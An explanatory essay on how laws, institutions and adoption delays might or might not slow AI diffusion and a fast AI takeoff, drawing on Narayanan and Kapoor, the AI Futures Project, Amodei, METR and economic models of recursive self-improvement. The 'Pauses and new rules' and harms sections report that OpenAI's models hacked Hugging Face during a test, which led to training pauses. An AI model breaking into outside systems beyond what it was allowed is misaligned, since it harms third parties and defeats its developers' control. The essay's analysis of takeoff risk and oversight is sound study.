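Few people dispute that AI has effects only when someone uses it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find this claim almost tautological. They think it matters because many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and the need for experiments, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

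But some users adopt AI very quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, lists AI companies, governments and armed forces as the users that matter most. AI companies are skilled users and need little permission to use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The contracts show that at least one large bureaucracy can buy AI quickly, though not how much soldiers use it.

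Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. But use rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some delays in adoption come from poor product design, which a developer can fix for millions of people in one update.

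### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on safety comes from about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old methods and a few variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, because testers often miss the ways complicated models fail. For example, Epic's sepsis tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked accurate on past records partly because doctors had already spotted the disease.

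Newer methods may not have predicted much better from only a few facts about each person, so the lag may be weak evidence of friction.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that suggests much less clinical use. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

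Whichever figure is closer to the truth, a doctor who asks an AI for advice can still reject it. An AI that treats patients alone needs much stronger proof, so we should expect advice to spread quickly and delegation slowly. Delegation would have the larger effect. If AI cuts a 15-minute appointment to ten minutes, a doctor can see 50% more patients, but if AI could treat patients alone, the number of doctors would no longer limit how many patients get care.

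Governments can also loosen the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give the EU's AI Act as an example of strict requirements for high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Why firms don't hire AI the way they hire people

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thinks people blame slow diffusion for AI's limited use when the real cause is AI's lack of ability. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that firms hire strangers all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and bad hires are expensive. An AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel concludes that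 firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such systems if they existed.

He thinks current models fall short mainly because they can't learn on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks. A person can learn each task from a few corrections, while training a model separately for each one would cost more than it saved.

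This probably explains much of the slow uptake of AI in 2025, since AI couldn't yet do most whole jobs at a worthwhile price.

Patel's comparison with hiring is weaker for jobs that need a licence. He quotes the argument that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately, but doctors trained abroad usually have to pass exams and repeat years of hospital training before they can practise in America. A firm with an AI accountant would likewise have to settle who signs the accounts and who is liable for mistakes.

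The comparison between an AI and a new employee is strong for ordinary office work. A new employee usually fits into a job that already exists, and an AI with the same abilities could do so too. It might even pay for itself before the firm reorganised, because salaries are often an office's largest expense, whereas the first factory motors saved only a little fuel.

### Fast but not instant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described how companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An individual developer can simply start using it. A large company adopts it many months later than a start-up, because:

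- lawyers and security staff have to approve it
- executives have to decide whether it is worth, say, $50 million
- managers have to plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers
- someone may have to rewrite old software that checks code before release

Amodei says the model can do the rewriting, but someone still has to tell it to. He thinks that once AI reaches what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", revenue in the trillions could follow in one or two years, or five at most.

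Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei benefits if customers and investors believe that it will spread quickly, and if they blame disappointing results on slow procurement rather than on the model. How he spends Anthropic's money is better evidence of his beliefs. The company has to reserve computing power a year or two ahead. If its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if he bought enough computing power for that and revenue came to only $800 billion, he says, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore buys less, and accepts that Anthropic will lose sales if adoption is faster than he planned.

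Anthropic's growth in 2026 supports his view on speed. Amodei put the company's annualised revenue at about $10 billion at the start of the year and guessed that growth would slow somewhat. Tenfold annual growth would have brought that figure to $38 billion by the end of July, but a single source cited by Reuters put it above $65 billion. Companies can evidently increase their spending on AI very fast.

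But spending on AI is still small compared with the value of the work AI might one day do. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. If the latest reported figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $1 for every $370 of those wages. Companies can also buy AI long before they learn to profit from it.

### Whether AI can do the work of its own adoption

Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the motor. Steve Newman suggests in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that AI might instead adapt itself to the job. He also suggests that start-ups and countries with few rules might adopt it early and outcompete the rest. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help its developers persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

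Suppose a company needs two years to introduce AI: ten months to connect its software and data, six to train staff, and eight to get approvals and make decisions. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast and halves the training time, the total falls to 12 months. If both become instant, the approvals and decisions still take eight months.

Managers could shorten the remaining eight months only by letting AI help make the decisions, which depends on how much they trust it. A new company with no old software and few committees could avoid most of the two years.

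*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists delays outside the company, including court cases, regulation and political opposition. It criticises people who assume that competition will remove these delays. A company can't get a court to rule sooner just because a rival is ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't the bottleneck. In law, for instance, both sides may use AI to produce more arguments without leaving clients any better off.

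Capable AI would therefore probably speed up its own adoption a lot, especially in new firms. The remaining delays would come mostly from people choosing to keep some decisions for themselves.

### Learning from real use

Even a company that wants to move fast may lack the experience to finish its product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and became better than any person within hours. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but each version could drive only a little more freely than the last because mistakes could kill people. By their count, this took more than two decades.

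In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay. Developers have to wait for failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the faults. Also, much of what an AI needs to know about a company is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting problem the "capability-reliability gap". If an AI agent has to complete n steps and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

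chance of completing the task = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 95% of the time. An agent can therefore look impressive in a demonstration but still need constant supervision. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy for this reason.

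The AI Futures Project answers the driving example by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If people need so little practice, driverless cars must be taking so long because today's AI learns inefficiently, and future AI may learn faster.

This is a good argument against treating two decades as inevitable, although a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move. But however little practice the software needs, a company also has to prove that its cars are safe, which takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving if safety is measured by deaths. We let a teenager drive after a short test because we know roughly how people who pass it behave, and because one bad driver can't make the same mistake in thousands of cars at once. AI that learns faster would shorten development but not this kind of proof.

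### What driverless cars and medicines really show

Google worked on driverless cars for 11 years before the public could use them, so that delay was not slow adoption, though people often cite driverless cars as a case of it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use the example to show how long it takes to finish a product, and they describe regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful.

It is less clear that a shortage of road experience caused the delay. Neural networks became the leading method for recognising objects in photographs only after 2012, so Google's engineers also lacked some of the methods they needed. In that case, the delay was partly a delay in invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention could speed up without limit.

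Waymo also didn't need wide adoption to improve. Its cars already crashed much less often than human drivers when the fleet was still tiny. This counts against the normal-technology argument, which Newman reads as implying that developers must deploy each version widely before they can make the next. Once the cars worked well, paid rides grew very fast. Money, vehicles and local laws still slow Waymo down, but a software company doesn't need to add vehicles to serve more customers. Slow adoption of an unfinished AI product is therefore poor evidence that a finished one will spread slowly.

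Medicines fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because most of the delay would remain even with a clever invention. They use drug testing as an example of learning that requires experiments. Without the FDA's review and the gaps between trials, human testing would still take about seven years instead of the current ten, mostly to recruit patients and wait for effects to appear. The FDA could shorten this by asking for less evidence, but diseases that progress slowly would take years to study under any regulator.

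Better AI could increase the number of new medicines much more than it speeds up each one. At the success rates for 2014 to 2023, about 11% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, from 39% to 78%, that share would rise to 22%. Patients would eventually get twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, but the first would arrive no sooner. If companies responded by testing many more candidates, their trials would compete for the same patients, which could slow recruitment further.

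Amodei accepts much of this argument. He says that even after AI can invent cures, companies will have to manufacture them and get them through regulation, and he recalls that getting COVID-19 vaccines to everyone took a year and a half. His worst-case example is the polio vaccine, which health workers are still trying to get to the last remote places decades after its invention.

The medicine analogy works well for fields where evidence comes slowly from the physical world, but poorly for fields where a computer can supply it. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof without physical experiments, and programmers can test code in minutes.

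### Whether history is still a guide

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with electricity because earlier technologies gave people better tools, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The essay suggests smartphones, search engines and social media as closer comparisons, which spread in years rather than decades.

It also uses chess to question whether people will stay in charge of the work. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By around 2013, adding a person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would limit much of the economy to the speed at which people work. If supervisors stopped improving the results, as in chess, firms would have a strong reason to remove them. Some would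 still keep them because the law requires it or because someone has to answer for mistakes.

The essay concedes, though, that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about the speed of adoption, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. That is true, but AI still has to pass through the same institutions. A hospital committee that takes a year to approve new software may take just as long to approve a far more important technology.

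The two rival teams have narrowed their disagreement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), their joint statement, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can arrive that soon, because they think developers can't build such a system in a laboratory without long feedback from the real world. The AI Futures Project thinks laboratories will more likely than not build one within the decade.

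### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Who made it | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both teams | On track |
| AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Narayanan and Kapoor | Mostly unfavourable, but not a direct test |
| AI companies will start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, without automating all office work | Patel | Revenue is probably ahead of schedule |
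| Anthropic's growth will slow somewhat in 2026 | Amodei | Growth seems to have sped up |

The teams named ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, among the benchmarks that AI might master. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, and by September a model had reached 62.7% on the standard test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both teams expected progress like this, so it doesn't favour either team's view.

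Narayanan and Kapoor expected human performance at persuasion to be close to the limit. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly, but the result still makes their prediction look less likely.

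AI's slow economic effects so far don't settle the main dispute, because both teams expected them. Neither team expected strong AGI before 2029. In November 2025, the median forecasts of three members of the AI Futures Project ranged from 2030 to 2035, two to four years later than in April.

A reliable assistant would be an earlier test. Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasts, that he would significantly change his view if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well without special preparation. Amodei said in February 2026 that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. That is fast progress, but few people would let an assistant book their flights if it failed about a third of the time.

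Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to prevent superintelligence even if AI begins to improve itself without much human help. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

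## How much friction would slow a fast AI takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and large companies to hold AI back, but a fast takeoff wouldn't start there. It would start in the few companies that build the most capable models and can use them to build better ones. Other kinds of work face more obstacles:

| Kind of work | Who has to agree | What else takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
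| AI research inside a laboratory | The laboratory itself | Computing power, experiments, human review |
| Office work | Each employer | Connecting software and data, training, decisions |
| Regulated services, such as medicine and taxis | A regulator, then insurers, doctors or customers | Proof of safety |
| Physical production | Investors and local governments | Building factories, machines and power supply |

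An AI company does not need outside customers or a licence to use its own model for research, so its models could become far more capable before most of the economy had adopted the earlier versions. Friction in the rest of the economy would still slow this research eventually, because the company has to pay for chips and find somewhere to put them.

### AI research inside laboratories

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research. Both Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discuss this problem. The best evidence comes from inside AI companies.

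In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

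To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was (凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

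The cost of the median researcher's daily AI use at OpenAI also rose steeply, from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August, judging by a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. But spending could rise even if the research got no faster.

The 26% figure doesn't measure speed either. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks could speed it up further. Anthropic cautioned in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace.

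By November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

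The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because METR's range includes figures well below two and its data included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight because one person's speed-up on a task isn't a speed-up of the whole company.

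Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should.

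### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of research would fit ten years of progress into five. A takeoff within months would require the pace to keep rising, which depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop. A better model helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce a better model. Working against this, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no people or chips. In the model, that happens when the strength of the loop is greater than 1:

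strength = return to research × productivity gain per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency

The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term, the number of index points gained per unit of efficiency on a logarithmic scale, at 6.5. The strength therefore passes 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%.

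Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025. A 9% gain per point compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, and the economists think even this is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them.

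But the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average wouldn't show. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his coauthors say the gain per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

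A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research a lot. If every gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. We would therefore expect a loop at half the necessary strength to roughly double the pace of research, but we would also see a doubled pace early in a much larger acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

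*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a slightly more favourable estimate by separating two kinds of progress. AI has to learn to do more of the research tasks and also do more work with each chip. If it only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

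For an acceleration to sustain itself, AI ability and efficiency must each double at least once for every doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for ability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He says this isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the result depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

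His model leaves out two possible bottlenecks, the chips for running experiments and the chips for training new models. Cunningham and his coauthors add data and human judgement. AI may also be making the easiest improvements first, as in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), in which case the early gains would overstate later ones. METR found no sign that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

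Even a strong feedback loop takes time, because the company has to train and test each new model before its researchers can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of the main quantities that determine how the loop behaves. If each round makes research 20% faster, four rounds a year roughly double the pace, while two raise it by 44%. Safety tests before a model's internal use can therefore slow a takeoff, even though no outside customer is involved.

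### How fixed steps limit the speed-up

Most work outside the laboratory includes steps that better AI can't shorten. The effect on the whole process is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. This is Amdahl's law, the same formula that explained why software releases rose less than coding did, except that s now stands for the share that does not speed up.

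Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years, seven of them in trials and review. If AI makes the other five years of work ten times as fast, that work takes six months and the whole process takes 7.5 years, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the speed-up would be 12/7, or about 1.7.

The limit is much higher where the fixed share is small. The company in the second row is the earlier example that needs two years to introduce AI, including eight months for approvals and decisions:

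| Process | Fixed share | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory research with a tenth of the time in human review | 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Introducing AI in a company | 33% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Developing a medicine | 58% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The laboratory's 10% is invented, but Anthropic has met the same problem. It found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In one future Anthropic describes, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more (The Decoder). By this formula, a hundredfold speed-up is possible only if fixed steps take up less than 1% of the original time. A company could get below 1% only by letting AI do nearly all of the checking.

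The share s can also change. After the tenfold speed-up, trials and review take up 93% of the time needed for a new medicine, so companies and patients have much more reason to demand that regulators shorten them. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that some of that time can be cut.

### How growth models treat friction

Economists' models of an AI takeoff can give very different answers partly because they treat friction differently. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses growth in chips and algorithms to estimate when AI could readily do a given share of the world's tasks. It measures what AI could do, so it leaves out most delays in adoption. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive for an economy to build up its equipment very quickly.

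Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti emphasise "weak links", the tasks that hold back output because other tasks can't replace them. A restaurant with unlimited robot cooks still can't serve more meals if it has one human waiter. Tadepalli gives a formula for this limit in AI research, and the same reasoning applies to other work:

highest possible gain = 1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula assumes that AI labour is unlimited and that everyone moves to the tasks that still need people.

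| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61, as in GATE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

The column for no substitution gives the same limits as the speed-up formula. Other reasonable values of σ give far higher limits. The right value is poorly known, and Tadepalli's range for it runs from 0 to 0.83. But all these limits are upper bounds, and an economy with a limited number of chips would stay far below the highest ones.

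Friction lowers a in this formula. If a law required people to do a tenth of the tasks, even though AI could do them, it would limit the gain to tenfold with no substitution. With σ at 0.61, the law would still allow a gain of several hundred times, so it might hardly slow a takeoff.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think regulation could slow the whole process. In their 2023 review of arguments about explosive growth, they found such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, which can't be predicted from a growth model.

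Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, deals with adoption most directly:

share of tasks automated = share AI could do × share of those that firms have adopted

The second share, adoption, follows the logistic S-curve. If AI could eventually do 60% of tasks, a midpoint estimate, and adoption levelled off at 80%, firms would automate 48% of tasks. If the share of tasks AI could do doubled overnight from 30% to 60% while firms had adopted only a tenth of what was possible, automation would rise from 3% to 6% of tasks. It would then rise further only as adoption moved up the S-curve.

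This probably overstates the delay, because Chen's curve doesn't get steeper when AI improves. Farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it gave them a larger gain, and firms would probably do the same with much better AI. Chen presents the model as a stress test of the economy, not as a forecast.

Rapid progress in AI research might also have limited economic effects even if adoption were fast. Cunningham and his coauthors point out that AI could improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but slowly at work with no clear right answer. At least for a while, AI needs only the first kind of ability to speed up its own development in the laboratory, whereas most of the economy needs both.

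Slow adoption can also slow research indirectly, by leaving AI companies with less revenue to spend on chips. This effect is probably weak now, because the companies spend mostly investors' money. It would become stronger if investors got tired of waiting for profits.

AI researchers expect a long gap between machines being able to do all human work and machines actually doing it. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that full automation requires deployment as well as ability. Few people can have a well-founded view about 2116, and changes in wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence that researchers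 expect friction than of how long that friction will last.

### What could weaken friction

Companies that fear losing customers to a rival, and governments that fear a rival's army, have a reason to adopt AI sooner. Competition also makes it harder for anyone to slow down alone. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would only change which company leads.

Competition is best at shortening delays that competitors control. A bank can shorten its own purchasing process, and a laboratory can review less of its code, though this may lead to more mistakes. Competition does little to speed up courts or clinical trials.

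Places with permissive rules can speed up a technology's spread if the product is ready. A company can train a model in one country and sell it over the internet in many others, so a single strict country can keep AI out of its own hospitals but can do little to slow progress elsewhere. Waymo, however, had permission in Arizona for years before it was ready to offer a service there. Permission also matters less when a product needs equipment, because even a government that welcomes AI-run factories has to wait for someone to build them.

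An emergency can remove friction quickly, as it did for the COVID-19 vaccines. But an emergency caused by AI could add friction, just as Cruise lost its permits after the accident in San Francisco. A large cyberattack could lead governments both to restrict the most capable models and to deploy AI quickly in their defences.

### Pauses and new rules

In 2026, AI companies themselves caused some of the friction inside their laboratories. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press.

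Short pauses barely slow a laboratory down. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, and work that doesn't depend on the paused training can continue. A laboratory would have to stop completely for six months of every year to cancel out a doubling of its pace. But the pauses show that a company will sometimes stop valuable work when it loses confidence in its controls, and a more serious incident could lead to a longer stop.

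In September, Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also favoured a slower pace but thought companies could set it themselves. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The EU had already postponed its strictest requirements for high-risk uses of AI.

Those European requirements mostly affect products, so they would slow hospitals and employers more than research laboratories. To slow a takeoff at its source, a government would have to limit training, chips or the use of AI in AI research. It would also need to know what happens inside AI companies. CSET says the public evidence on this comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, although governments have begun to require some transparency.

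Local opposition may slow AI laboratories sooner than national law does. Cunningham and his coauthors note that it ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years. If AI research needs more and more chips, a town that refuses a data centre slows research as well as construction. But companies can build elsewhere, so the cancelled projects overstate the lost computing power.

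### Why harms may arrive before benefits

A hospital that wants to treat patients with AI has to prove that the AI is safe, settle who is liable and persuade its staff, while a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without doing any of this. Most benefits also require many people to adopt a technology, but one skilled attacker can do a lot of damage.

Suppose an attacker and a software company discover the same flaw in a hospital's software on the same day. AI then makes both of them ten times as fast, but the hospital still takes 60 days to test and install a repair:

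| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker writes an attack | 20 days | 2 days |
| Company writes a repair | 10 days | 1 day |
| Hospital installs it | 60 days | 60 days |
| Time the hospital is exposed to the attack | 50 days | 59 days |

The hospital is exposed for longer even though AI helped both sides equally, because only the defence includes a fixed step. In this example, less friction would make the hospital safer. The company could also use AI to find the flaw before selling the software, so that the hospital is never exposed.

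Misuse has bottlenecks too. AI companies try to make their models refuse to help with biological weapons, and someone who wants to make one also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The argument that misuse could spread quickly is therefore stronger for fraud and hacking, which need little beyond a computer, than for weapons.

A laboratory's new model can also cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented that.

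Friction does delay the harms of widespread use. Chen argues that if employers replace workers quickly, wages and spending could fall, which would push other employers to cut costs by using more AI. Slower adoption would give governments time to adjust taxes and benefits, and workers time to find other jobs. Friction also keeps some bad products away from the public, though it didn't keep out Epic's sepsis tool, as it should have.

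### The best pace when harms show up through use

Regulators want to know whether a technology is dangerous before people use it widely, but sometimes only use can reveal the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. We learn about a technology by using it, but we may not be able to undo the harm. If we wait, we can still learn something as other research advances, but we get the benefits later.

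Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case full use would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years. If it is dangerous, full use would cause $200 billion of permanent damage. A pilot at a tenth of the scale would bring a tenth of the benefit or damage and show within a year whether the technology is safe.

| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
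| Full use now | +$100 billion | −$200 billion | $70 billion |
| Pilot for a year, then decide | +$91 billion | −$20 billion | $79.9 billion |
| Wait for a year and learn the answer from research | +$90 billion | $0 | $81 billion |
| Wait for a year, learn nothing, then start full use | +$90 billion | −$200 billion | $61 billion |

Waiting is the best choice if research will reveal the danger, but if only use can reveal it, the pilot is best and waiting is worst. If the possible damage were $50 billion instead of $200 billion, full use now would be best, with an expected value of $85 billion. These calculations assume that the pilot would reveal the danger, but a small one might miss a rare harm, as the trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine did.

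A regulator has a harder problem than this, because the company usually knows more about the technology and may gain more from success than it loses from harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the regulator's safest policy is an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. The company can always go more slowly than the cap allows. If it does so because of private bad news, society benefits without the regulator having to learn the news.

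They also show that, among equally safe policies, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The same approach works if waiting gives people time to develop protections, such as better safety methods or new laws.

Ordinary friction is a poor substitute for a limit that loosens as evidence of safety comes in. A slow purchasing department delays safe and dangerous products alike, and it doesn't speed up when good evidence arrives. Clinical trials are closer to such a limit, because each phase exposes more people only after the last one has gone well. Rules that let robotaxi fleets grow in steps would also be closer.

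Applying a speed limit to a takeoff would be much harder. The theory assumes one regulator that can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap. But several countries have AI companies, and even METR's reviewers could publish only what Anthropic allowed. A limit on the number of customers would also not restrict research inside the laboratory. To slow that research, the regulator would have to cap something it can measure, such as the computing power a company uses for training or the number of AI agents it runs.
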